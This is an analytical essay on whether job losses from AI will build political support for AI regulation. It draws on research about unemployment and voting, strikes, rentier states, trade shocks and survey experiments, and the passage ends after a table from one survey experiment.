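The companies don't all want the same thing. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown across the leading AI companies, arguing that rapid advances had become a threat to society's existence, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked the industry to slow down. Garekar reports that leaders at Google supported a coordinated slowdown.

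When CEOs called for an AI slowdown, Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). On 13 September he still accepted that guardrails could be added (Ingham, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*, 2026). By the next day he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026).

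In Gary, officials feared U.S. Steel's reaction although the company had said little. In this case, the heads of several leading companies publicly asked for restraint, and the president still refused because he feared losing to China. The China argument evidently no longer depends on AI developers making it, so they can't withdraw it by changing their minds.

There are reasons to be cautious about the executives' requests. Trump and his allies called them overblown or self-serving, and a large developer could benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford. A company also risks little by asking for a slowdown that the government is likely to refuse. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's plan to go public that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow down on its own (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A company can refuse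 to slow down alone and still sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, because slowing down alone loses customers to rivals and may reduce the overall danger very little.

### Spending on elections

The disagreement also shows in campaign money. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give the money to candidates, support opposing policies. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law that overrides the states'. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors, while OpenAI's chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant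 backing from Anthropic.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. That is a lot for a single industry, but only about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on congressional races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran in a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. When the campaign against Bores began, Leading the Future's organisers said that state laws like his would slow American progress and help China. He lost, so Leading the Future could claim to have punished a legislator for regulating AI, and other legislators may have noticed. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending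 did not replace Bores with an opponent of regulation.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, where money can't change who wins but may earn a new member's goodwill. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The same night, voters opposed data centres in nearly all the ballot measures about them. One race is weak evidence, especially since most Republicans whom either network backed in close contests lost. But Andrews evidently expected to gain votes by linking Graham to data centres, whereas no mayor of Gary would have expected to gain votes by attacking the steel mill.

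## Whether people who lose work keep their political influence

Voters in South Carolina could reject the AI industry's preferred candidate whether or not they had jobs. But workers can also influence politics by striking, and a government that depends on taxes from wages has reason to keep wage earners productive and reasonably content. People who lose work to AI could therefore be less able to get regulation, even if they want it as much as ever.

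### Voting after losing a job

In Norway's 2019 local elections, turnout was 25 percentage points lower among unemployed people than among employed people. Part of such gaps exists because the people most at risk of unemployment, such as the young and the less educated, vote less whether or not they lose a job. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap remains after accounting for this.

In 1982 the political scientist Steven Rosenstone argued that unemployment makes people withdraw from politics, because someone struggling to keep "body and soul together" has little attention to spare. He found that Americans who lost their jobs shortly before the 1974 election voted less, while those who had been out of work for months voted at nearly the normal rate. *Beyond Opportunity Costs* (Aytaç, Rau and Stokes, 2018) extended the analysis to twenty national elections between 1974 and 2014, using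 government surveys in which people reported whether they had voted. Losing a job lowered turnout by about 7 percentage points both in 1982, when unemployment was highest, and in 2000, when it was lowest. But in 1982, people who had been jobless for about three months were 3.8 points more likely to vote than people in their first month, while in 2000 the gain was only 1.1 points and not statistically significant. With three exceptions, this recovery in turnout appeared in elections held when unemployment was above 5.7% and was absent below that.

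Aytaç and colleagues think campaigns cause the recovery. When unemployment is high, challengers blame the government for it, and jobless people who had blamed themselves become angry instead. The researchers tested this on about 700 unemployed Americans in October 2016. Reading about a woman who couldn't find work made people feel less guilty but no keener to vote. Adding a passage that blamed politicians made people angrier and raised their stated intention to vote by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and by half a point among those who had not voted in 2012. Intentions overstate actual voting, but the difference between the two texts still suggests that knowing others are out of work is not enough to make unemployed people keener to vote.

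People who lose their jobs to AI today do so while US unemployment is low, at 4%, and jobless Americans have usually not voted under those conditions. Candidates could get them to vote without a recession by making AI layoffs a campaign issue, although the experiment tested only the effect of blaming politicians, not companies.

High unemployment also affects people who still have jobs. Burden and Wichowsky (2014) challenged the view that a poor economy depresses turnout in *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer*. An earlier version of their work found that in presidential elections from 1976 to 2008, a state's turnout rose by one percentage point for every two-point rise in its unemployment rate, according to *Unemployment and voter turnout* from The Journalist's Resource. The unemployed still voted less than people with jobs, but the gap was smaller in states with higher unemployment.

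These estimates imply that lower turnout among the unemployed would hardly change an election. If unemployment rose from 4% to 10% and everyone newly out of work became 7 points less likely to vote, turnout in the labour force would fall by about 0.4 points. The state-level estimate implies that the same increase in unemployment would raise turnout across the electorate by 3 points. This is a large extrapolation, but it suggests that the public as a whole might press harder for action on jobs even as people who had lost their jobs participated less.

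A better way to isolate the effect of job loss is to compare people who lost their jobs in the four weeks before Election Day with people who lost theirs in the four weeks after. The two groups should be very similar, except that only the first was out of work on Election Day. In a study that made this comparison, described in Washington Monthly's *Does Unemployment Make People More Likely to Vote?* (2012), job loss lowered turnout in states with low unemployment and raised it in states with high unemployment.

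Mass layoffs affect turnout less than general unemployment does, and they slightly reduce it. In *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations*, Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum (2026) used data including about 85,000 layoff notices to match US counties where employers had announced large layoffs with similar counties in the same state. Turnout fell by 0.14 points after a large announcement, because Republicans lost more votes than Democrats gained. The study found no detectable change in which party won and no sign that local governments responded with more generous benefits. The comparison held local unemployment constant, so the result doesn't contradict Burden and Wichowsky's, but it suggests that isolated layoffs, which are mostly what AI has caused so far, give the affected places little extra influence. Some of those places also lose voters. Nebraska Public Media reports in *Tyson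 plant closure hindered voter turnout in Dawson County primary election* that primary turnout fell after the meat company Tyson closed a plant with about 3,000 jobs in Dawson County, Nebraska, probably because so many workers and their families had moved away.

### Young people and automation

In Europe, the effect of unemployment on voting depends heavily on age. *Doubly disadvantaged* (Azzollini, 2023) followed British people between 1991 and 2020 and compared their voting before and after unemployment. On average, unemployment reduced voting by about 5% of a standard deviation, or roughly two percentage points. The effect was about four times as large at age 20, and weak or absent after 35. *Unemployment, workplace socialization, and electoral participation* (Österman and Brännlund, 2023) also found a modest fall, mostly among the young, in Swedish records of nine elections. One explanation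 is that people form voting habits early, partly from colleagues. If so, the clearest job losses from AI so far, among workers aged 22 to 25, are in the group whose participation is easiest to reduce. However, many of these workers have degrees, and graduates vote more than other people their age.

The effect can last after people find work. In 26 European countries, people who had once been unemployed for a long time were 9% less likely to vote than others, and up to 13% less likely in regions with low unemployment (Azzollini 2021, *The Scar Effects of Unemployment on Electoral Participation*). The study compared different people at one point in time, so some of the gap may have existed before the job losses.

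*From Layoffs to Ballot Boxes* (Grøtting, 2024), a master's thesis with unusually good data, compared each person's turnout across three elections for nearly a million Norwegians. Being unemployed in the month of an election made the same person 2.1 percentage points more likely to vote, so the 25-point turnout gap between employed and unemployed people came entirely from other differences between them. The thesis used monthly records, whereas the annual data in earlier studies often can't show whether someone lost a job before or after polling day. But three elections in one rich country with generous benefits are a narrow basis for predicting American behaviour.

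Some people become more politically active after losing their jobs. In Brazil, workers dismissed in mass layoffs were more likely to join a political party and to run for local office. But automation may reduce participation more than other causes of job loss do. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) found that turnout in US federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in counties more exposed to industrial robots, but not in counties more exposed to import competition, although both reduced incomes by similar amounts. Based on a survey experiment, they attribute the difference to beliefs about whether government intervention works. People may see little point in voting if they think politicians can't stop automation.

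The belief that AI replaces more work than it creates may already discourage people who still have jobs from engaging in politics. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* surveyed 37,079 people in 38 European countries and found that those who held this belief were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged on technology issues. The paper also reports two preregistered experiments and concludes that the belief itself reduces engagement. This weakens the prediction that fear of AI will strengthen regulation, because frightened people will push for regulation only if they believe politics can help them.

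### Striking when a machine can do the work

A strike works by costing the employer more than the union's demands would. Suppose a strike costs a company $10 million a day and meeting the demands would cost $200 million. The company loses money by holding out for more than 20 days. If software can do 80% of the strikers' work, the strike costs only $2 million a day and the company can hold out for 100 days, by which time many strikers will have run out of savings. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions this loss of union leverage only in passing, but it could happen long before AI can do every job.

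In August 1983, about 675,000 telephone workers struck against AT&T for three weeks. Automatic switching connected most calls as usual, and managers handled many of the rest. The unions still won a pay rise, perhaps because repairs and installations were piling up, so automating most of the work did not remove all of their leverage.

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, before AI had taken away their bargaining power. The Writers Guild of America had asked for limits on AI, and the studios had offered annual meetings to discuss technology. After a strike of almost five months, the studios agreed that AI output would not count as a writer's work when deciding credit and pay, and that they would not force writers to use AI. Actors struck for almost four months and won the right to consent to, and be paid for, digital copies of themselves. No AI system could yet write a series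 that a studio would broadcast, so the studios still needed the writers. But the contracts did not stop studios from using AI or guarantee anyone a job.

By the next dispute, AI was closer to being able to replace striking workers. Video-game performers struck from July 2024 until June 2025, mainly over AI. Their agreement lets performers suspend their consent to new material from their digital replicas during a strike. Without that clause, a company could have kept generating new dialogue in an actor's voice while the actor was on strike.

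Dockworkers had a much stronger position. About 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas on 1 October 2024 and returned after three days with the promise of a 62% pay rise over six years. They settled the dispute over automation in January 2025, just before a second strike deadline. The new contract prohibits fully automated equipment and requires employers to add workers when they introduce certain semi-automated cranes. A port strike delays ships from the first day, and employers can't quickly replace the strikers with machines because automating a port takes years of construction. The union also struck five weeks before a presidential election. President Biden could have sought a court order sending the workers back but declined, and Donald Trump publicly supported their opposition to automation that December.

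The strikes suggest that workers can limit automation if they bargain before the technology is ready. Call-centre workers may have far less time to do this than dockworkers, because their employers can replace them with software in weeks. Most people whose work AI can do have no union. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to one, and programmers and customer-service staff rarely do. Most of them stand to lose the power they have as individuals to threaten to quit. Anyone hoping to build a labour movement against frontier AI would have to organise workers while they are still hard to replace.

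Unions have also had more influence on job protection than on AI safety regulation. In September 2024 Newsom signed two California bills on digital replicas that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had sought. The same month he vetoed SB 1047, the bill on dangerous models, which the union had supported. He had other reasons to treat the bills differently, but the actors' expertise and bargaining power were more relevant to the use of their own voices than to how a developer should test its models.

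### Governments that no longer need workers

Even workers who never strike or vote have some influence, because governments need them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence does more to keep states responsive than elections do. A state needs its people to earn taxable incomes, so it educates them and protects their property. It also needs them as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and as officials, who can soften or obstruct a bad policy. If AI did most of this work, governments would lose less by ignoring what citizens wanted, even if elections continued. No one would have to plan this, since countries and companies that kept humans in charge could fall behind those that didn't.

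Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument but focus on the people who control AI. They write that powerful actors care about ordinary people because those people make them money or can remove them from power. AI that replaces labour eliminates the first reason and weakens the second, because people without incomes find it hard to make demands. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If AI companies came to provide a share as large as oil does in those two countries, that would be a sign of the intelligence curse.

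A government that got most of its money from AI companies would lose more from a rule that reduced their profits, and would gain less by pleasing the voters who wanted the rule. In the official's inequality, tax revenue would replace jobs on one side, and B, the political benefit of regulating, would shrink on the other.

### What oil has done to democracy

Both arguments rely on a comparison with rentier states, which get their income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their people's work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He proposed that their rulers could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces, and that they had less need for an educated workforce, which often demands a say in government.

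Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed countries over long periods, in some cases starting before a country produced any oil, and found that growing dependence on resources did not generally make a country more authoritarian. They argued that oil had often been found in places that were already undemocratic or had weak states. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only around the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries. Before that, foreign companies had kept most of the profits.

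If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters who receives the money from AI. An oil state usually owns its oil, but private companies own the leading AI models, so a government gets only what it collects in taxes. A government that failed to tax the companies would not become a rentier state, though it might be poor and dependent on them in other ways.

Oil wealth can also pay for welfare without giving people any power. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head and an equally long-lived autocracy. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, although Omanis still could not vote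 their ruler out. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers feared a revolt.

### Whether votes are enough

People who lose their jobs can still vote, and pensioners' political influence evidently doesn't depend on their own labour. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet they vote at high rates and politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. But pensioners live in states that still need other people's labour, so their example can't show what votes would achieve if governments needed almost nobody's labour. The right to vote has also sometimes depended on economic standing. Britain, for example, denied it to people receiving poor relief until 1918.

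Existing democracies have also mostly survived resource booms. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its state fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine accept the general point, citing a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, offers a formal model of why it matters whether strong institutions or resource money comes first. In the model, institutions that already constrain leaders continue to do so when the money arrives, but unconstrained leaders have little reason to accept limits afterwards. This protection can fail, as it did in Venezuela, which had held competitive elections since 1958 but became less democratic during the oil boom of the 2000s.

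One reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* on the online forum LessWrong objected that Norway and Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. That is fair, and it weakens Norway as a reassuring example as well as Congo as an alarming one. Drago and Laine also think AI would be worse than oil, because it will not run out and could replace the soldiers and officials whom even an oil state needs. This is the hardest part of the argument to test, because no government has ever been able to do without its people, so there is no historical evidence on whether elections would still bind one that could.

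*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power, but a financial crash or a popular revolt could interrupt it. The LessWrong commenter objected that an AI able to do every job would probably be dangerous in more direct ways first.

Governments will need tax revenue from wage earners for some time. In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that in Anthropic's most extreme economic scenario, labour's share of US national income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%. The share of its revenue that comes from wages would then fall from 75% to 62%. That is a large change for a few years, but capital would provide about 38% of revenue, not far above Norway's share from oil.

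*Token Taxes* argues that governments should tax AI use now, before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The tax would be based on the amount of text that models process. The timing makes sense because voters can most easily demand such a tax while the government still needs them. But the tax would also make the budget depend on AI use, the dependence Drago and Laine warn about. A legislature could reduce that risk by paying the money directly to citizens, as Alaska has done with part of its oil wealth since 1982. Alaskans have defended those payments at the polls, though state politicians have cut them when oil revenue fell.

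## Whom workers blame for job losses from trade and machines

Most people who lose work can still vote, but how they vote depends partly on what they blame for the loss. In the pollution cases, workers suspected a rule was the cause, so fear for jobs worked against regulation. In trade, that fear has usually increased support for government intervention. The trade agreements of the 1990s removed tariffs, which restrict business, so workers who feared for their jobs wanted the government to intervene more, while companies that hoped to build factories in Mexico wanted it to intervene less.

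Job losses from AI look more like those from trade. An employer can replace a call-centre worker with software because no rule prevents it, not because regulation has made her too expensive.

### NAFTA and the China shock

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in January 1994 and began removing tariffs between the United States and Mexico. Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire, had campaigned against it when he ran for president in 1992, warning of a "giant sucking sound" as jobs went south, and won 19% of the vote. Unions also opposed it. The Clinton administration replied with a letter from 283 economists who saw no basis for predictions that large numbers of jobs would leave, and Clinton called the agreement a "job winner". The House approved it in November 1993 by 234 votes to 200, though most of Clinton's fellow Democrats voted against it.

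The opponents were right about some places. In *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2021) scored US counties by how much their jobs in 1990 depended on industries that Mexico was good at exporting and that American tariffs protected. Employment in the most exposed quarter of counties tracked employment in the least exposed quarter until 1993, but had fallen about 5–8% behind by 2000. The population of the exposed counties did not fall, so the people who lost work mostly stayed and voted there.

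The rise of Chinese imports was a larger shock. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) used the mix of industries in each local labour market to measure its exposure to these imports. If furniture imports from China rise by $10,000 for every furniture worker in the country, a town where a fifth of workers make furniture has an exposure of $2,000 per worker, while a town that depends on a hospital has an exposure close to zero. Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more furniture, so the economists used only the part of the increase they could predict from China's exports to other rich countries.

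They found that Chinese competition explained a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. They also compared an area at the 75th percentile of exposure to that competition with one at the 25th. Between 2000 and 2007, the more exposed area lost an extra 4.5% of its manufacturing jobs, and the share of its adults in work fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points. Equitable Growth (2025) puts the national loss at 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs over seven years, which is modest for the whole US labour market but was devastating for the towns that made goods competing with Chinese imports.

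### How these shocks moved votes

Counties exposed to NAFTA had been solidly Democratic, with Republicans winning only 38% of their House vote. Choi and colleagues estimate that by around 2000 these counties had moved about 4.4 points towards the Republicans relative to the least exposed counties. In a survey of the same people in 1992 and 1994, those who wanted limits on imports in 1992 had moved towards the Republican Party two years later.

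This was an odd way to protest against NAFTA, since Republicans had supplied most of the votes for it in the House. The researchers argue that many textile workers agreed with Republicans about abortion and guns but had voted Democratic for economic reasons, and that they had less reason to stay with the party once a Democratic president promoted NAFTA. Other events in 1994, including an ambitious Republican campaign for Congress, may also have shifted votes, and the estimate shrinks noticeably when the researchers allow for differences in education. But if the researchers are right, angry voters punished the politician they held responsible without getting, or even voting for, the protection they wanted.

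The effect of Chinese competition on American elections is less clear. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compared congressional districts as the earlier study had compared labour markets. Between 2002 and 2010, the probability of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed district than in the less exposed one. Yet the Republican share of the vote hardly changed. The party seems to have gained a few votes in close races and lost some where it had been winning easily. In presidential elections, the shift towards the Republican candidate between 2000 and 2008 was about one point. Both estimates are borderline statistically significant.

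Exposed counties with white majorities became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while other exposed counties became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost in both. Other researchers who used different years and a different measure of exposure found an overall shift towards Democrats. Choi and colleagues suspect that the response to NAFTA was clearer because people had heard much more about it. Between the 1980s and 2005, all three television networks substantially increased their coverage of trade, imports and jobs only in 1992–1993. China's entry into the American market got little such attention, although it involved more imports.

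In Europe, the radical right gained votes. Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied 76 elections in fifteen countries between 1988 and 2007. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of regional exposure to Chinese imports raised the radical right's vote share, which averaged 5%, by about 0.7 percentage points. Service and public-sector workers shifted about as much as manufacturing workers, although they could not lose their jobs to Chinese factories. People apparently responded to what was happening to their region as well as to their own prospects.

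These shifts are small, but legislators responded to the underlying losses. Autor and colleagues cite work by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, who found that members of Congress from districts exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to vote for protectionist bills. The effect was the same size in safe Democratic and safe Republican seats and about twice as large in competitive ones. This is good evidence that local job losses can change how legislators vote, even if few of them lose their seats.

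Chinese imports grew fastest after 2001, but the United States did not impose broad tariffs on them until 2018. Those tariffs did not noticeably raise employment in the regions they protected, at least through 2023. Even so, residents of those regions became more likely to vote for Donald Trump in 2020 and 2024. Politicians can evidently win votes by acting against what voters blame for job losses, even if the jobs don't come back.

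### Whether opinions changed

*People not Places* (Ansolabehere and Aviña, 2025) found that almost all the associations between local exposure to trade and people's views on trade, immigration, international cooperation and military action were negligible. It used 641,955 survey responses collected between 2006 and 2023, combining about 300 questions into scales for the four topics. People were not more hostile to trade in counties where manufacturing employment had fallen, or where more workers had asked for government help after losing jobs to imports. Even being unemployed made little difference. Party and ideology mattered more, especially for views on immigration.

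With so many responses, these results are unlikely to be due to chance. But the study reports simple correlations, without the step that Autor and colleagues used to isolate changes originating in China. It also compares people within the same year, so it would miss a nationwide change in mood, as some of the climate surveys would have.

The findings on votes could be right even if local exposure changed nobody's opinion. The voters who left the Democrats over NAFTA already wanted protection, but trade now counted when they chose a party. Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, suggest that people may instead rely on cues from politicians and support whoever seems likely to protect them, without forming a clear view of each policy. In either case, a pollster who compared support for AI rules between cities with many and few exposed workers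 might find no difference and wrongly conclude that job losses had no political effect.

### Paying workers who lost out to trade

In *Costly Jobs*, a study of US counties, Margalit (2011) found that presidents lose more votes when jobs are lost to foreign competition than when they are lost for other reasons. He compared petitions to Trade Adjustment Assistance with layoffs and with changes in the president's vote share. This federal programme offered income support and retraining to workers who lost their jobs because of trade. People filed 22,287 petitions on behalf of 2.1 million employees between 1996 and 2004, according to *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase with 'off-shoring'* (2011), a summary of the research.

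In 2004, trade-related job losses reduced George W. Bush's vote share by about 0.2 percentage points nationally and more than 4 points in the worst-hit counties, according to Margalit's own account, quoted by Good Authority. Margalit thought Bush probably made up the national loss with votes gained from trade's benefits to the economy. The summary gives a rate of one vote lost for every 7.1 jobs lost. At that rate, the roughly 142,000 job cuts attributed to AI in 2026 would lose a president about 20,000 votes, too few to matter outside a very close state. The rate could be quite different for AI, but it shows why the layoffs so far are unlikely to change an election result unless people who still have jobs react too.

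Margalit also found that the penalty was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help. Such places may have differed in other ways, such as how well organised their workers were. Balcazar and Lee have stronger evidence, because the programme assigned petitions to investigators almost at random and some investigators were habitually slow. The law required a decision within 40 days, but in 2009 the average was 153. Getting slower investigators raised Trump's share of a county's vote in 2016. The effect was bigger where unions were active, presumably because news of the delays spread among their members.

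Trade Adjustment Assistance was too small to compensate most people. Choi and colleagues calculate that, even on generous assumptions, petitions covered only about 5% of the jobs lost in counties exposed to NAFTA. In areas exposed to Chinese imports, the increase in federal disability payments was more than thirty times the increase in trade assistance, so a programme meant for people too ill to work replaced much more of the lost income. Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped accepting new petitions in 2022.

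A similar programme for AI would also struggle to identify the people it had harmed. Investigators had to establish whether trade had caused a layoff, which they could do by contacting the firm and its customers, but there is no layoff to investigate when a graduate is never hired. Compensation would make threats of job losses less effective, but it would also soften the anger that might otherwise help to pass a law on AI safety.

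### Votes for people who blamed foreigners

Industrial robots have probably eliminated fewer American jobs than Chinese imports did. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that robots eliminated about 400,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007. In 2018, Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Trump had nonetheless done significantly better in the 2016 presidential election in local labour markets that had adopted more robots, even after they allowed for trade and offshoring. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if the use of robots had not increased in the years just before the election.

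Autor and colleagues calculate that Trump would also have lost the same three states if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Both claims could be true, because he won each state by less than a percentage point and almost anything that helped him could have been decisive. The calculations are therefore little evidence of how strongly people react to losing work to a machine.

Massimo Anelli, Colantone and Stanig did a similar study of Western Europe. To estimate how vulnerable each person was to robots, they used age, sex and education to predict what job that person would have held before robots spread. They then combined this with how fast the person's country was adopting robots. They didn't use people's current jobs because robots may already have pushed the most vulnerable into other work. More vulnerable people were more likely to vote for the radical right. They were also less satisfied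 with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics, which fits the finding that American counties exposed to robots had lower turnout.

Trump in 2016 and Europe's radical-right parties campaigned on tariffs and limits on immigration, not on restricting robots. Using a national survey from 2016, the political scientist Nicole Wu found that Americans whose jobs were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to favour restricting immigration, even when she controlled for the usual explanations of such views. She later found that the reaction depended on party, with Republicans more inclined to respond to automation by favouring restrictions on foreigners. Diana Mutz has argued that Americans blame trade for job losses caused more by automation, and that this mistake makes them more hostile to trade.

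The evidence that workers misplace the blame is weaker than it may look. Chinese imports destroyed many jobs, so a worker who blames them is often right. If imports explain a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment, machines don't necessarily explain the rest, and economists still disagree about how much machines explain. The jobs easiest to automate are also often the easiest to move abroad, so Wu's survey can't fully separate people who misjudged the threat from people who faced both threats.

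In an experiment by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik, people read a news story about layoffs at a factory. The stated cause was chosen at random from new technology, weaker demand, bad management and moving production abroad. People then chose whether the government should do nothing, help the workers financially or restrict imports. Reading about layoffs made them want more government action, mainly import restrictions, and the demand for restrictions rose most when production had moved to a poorer country. Only bad management made them more willing to help the workers financially.

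Participants in that experiment couldn't choose to restrict the technology, so it can't show whether they would have. Voters had much the same problem, because no major party was offering a policy against robots equivalent to a tariff, which is familiar and which a president can sometimes impose alone. Foreign competitors are also better political targets than machines. Margalit thinks voters punish presidents more for offshoring because it has a recognisable "villain", a foreign country. Balcazar and Lee cite experiments in which naming a foreign culprit turned people against globalisation even when the cause of their troubles was domestic.

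### What misplaced blame does to regulation

Suppose a factory loses 1,000 jobs, 300 to imports and 700 to machines. A tariff that kept out every import would bring back at most 300, and possibly fewer, because a company that has to pay American wages has more reason to buy robots. The politician who imposed the tariff could still claim to have acted, and legislators would have less reason to spend time on automation, which would remain as unregulated as before.

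Something like this may already have happened to young programmers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire from abroad. His proclamation cited high unemployment among recent computer-science graduates. Possible reasons for their difficulty include AI, higher interest rates and the end of the industry's hiring boom after the pandemic. The government responded by restricting foreign workers, and the measure did not affect companies that used software instead of junior staff.

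Workers can also blame AI for job losses it didn't cause. If executives cite AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, voters may demand action on AI. Their demands would then lead to more AI rules than the real losses justified, although those rules would save few jobs.

### When the blame fell on banks

The recession that began in 2007 coincided with falling concern about climate change, but it also led to the strictest American financial regulation since the 1930s. President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, when unemployment was 9.4%. The law created a consumer protection agency for financial products, put much of derivatives trading under supervision and required regular stress tests of the largest banks. Bankers warned that it would reduce lending and slow the recovery. But many voters thought reckless banks had caused the recession, and in a Pew Research Center poll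 in spring 2010, about six in ten Americans said stricter regulation of big financial companies was a good idea.

The day after Obama signed the law, the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, announced that he did not have the votes for a climate bill. The comparison is unusually good because the president, the Congress and the unemployment rate were the same for both. The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is that voters blamed the recession on banks. High unemployment doesn't seem to have made Congress reluctant to regulate in general.

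The two cases also differed in ways other than blame. The climate bill threatened jobs in particular states, and several Democratic senators represented places that depended on coal or heavy industry. Taxpayers had also just rescued the banks, which gave people a grievance besides unemployment. The banks still had some influence despite being blamed. They secured weaker limits on their investments, and car dealers won an exemption from the new consumer agency. In 2018, when unemployment was below 4% and the crisis was a decade old, Congress loosened the rules for many medium-sized and large banks.

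### Whether AI is easier to blame

AI is probably easier to blame for job losses than robots were. Many employers now say publicly that AI is the reason for a layoff, which few did with robots. The leading AI developers are famous, while most people could not have named a company that made robots. Some of the developers' chief executives have predicted mass unemployment, which makes it hard for them to deny responsibility if it comes. Many office workers also use AI products every day and can see which of their tasks AI can do.

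Other features of AI make blame harder to assign. Autor and colleagues suggest that trade had such a strong political effect because its damage was so concentrated. Technological change has reached professionals in wealthy cities as well as factory workers, so job losses from AI may never be as concentrated as those in a town whose textile mill closed. The leading AI companies in America are also American, so voters have no foreign country to blame as they did for offshoring. Margalit found that voters reacted less when jobs went to domestic competitors. Experiments can test whether people react the same way to job losses from AI and from offshoring.

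People angry about job losses could also blame someone other than the developers. A dismissed accountant might blame the employer who bought the software and want longer notice or severance pay. Or she might blame the president and vote for the other party, as Democrats did after NAFTA.

Even if people blamed AI developers for job losses as firmly as they blamed banks after the 2008 crisis, that might not lead to a law like the Dodd-Frank Act. Banks caused unemployment by failing, so rules that made them safer also addressed the reason people had lost their jobs. AI replaces workers when it works as intended, and a well-tested model may replace more of them than an unreliable one. Voters angry about layoffs therefore have less reason to demand AI safety regulation than voters in 2010 had to demand stress tests for banks. An AI failure that shut down banks or power stations and put people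 out of work would be much more like the 2008 crisis, because rules that made AI safer could then also protect jobs.

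## What experiments show about job fears and support for AI rules

In survey experiments, researchers can ask people about AI directly. Past recessions, factory closures and trade agreements provide only indirect evidence of how people will react to losing work to AI, because AI caused none of those losses. In the experiments, researchers give randomly chosen groups different information, for example that AI will eliminate jobs or that it will create them, and then compare which policies each group supports. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the information.

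### When AI destroys jobs and when it creates them

Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, reports a conjoint experiment from 2019 with 932 people in five countries. Each person saw five pairs of algorithms and had to choose which one in each pair to prohibit. Seven features varied at random. They included the risk that the algorithm would put the respondent and similar people out of work, whether it would create jobs elsewhere in society, and whether it discriminated or collected data without consent. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people would prohibit an algorithm:

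| | High unemployment risk | New jobs | Data collected without consent | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| UK | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | −3* | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9* | +4* |
| India | +7 | −7* | +8 | +2* |

Asterisks mark effects that are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The Indian unemployment figure is for a "somewhat high" risk.

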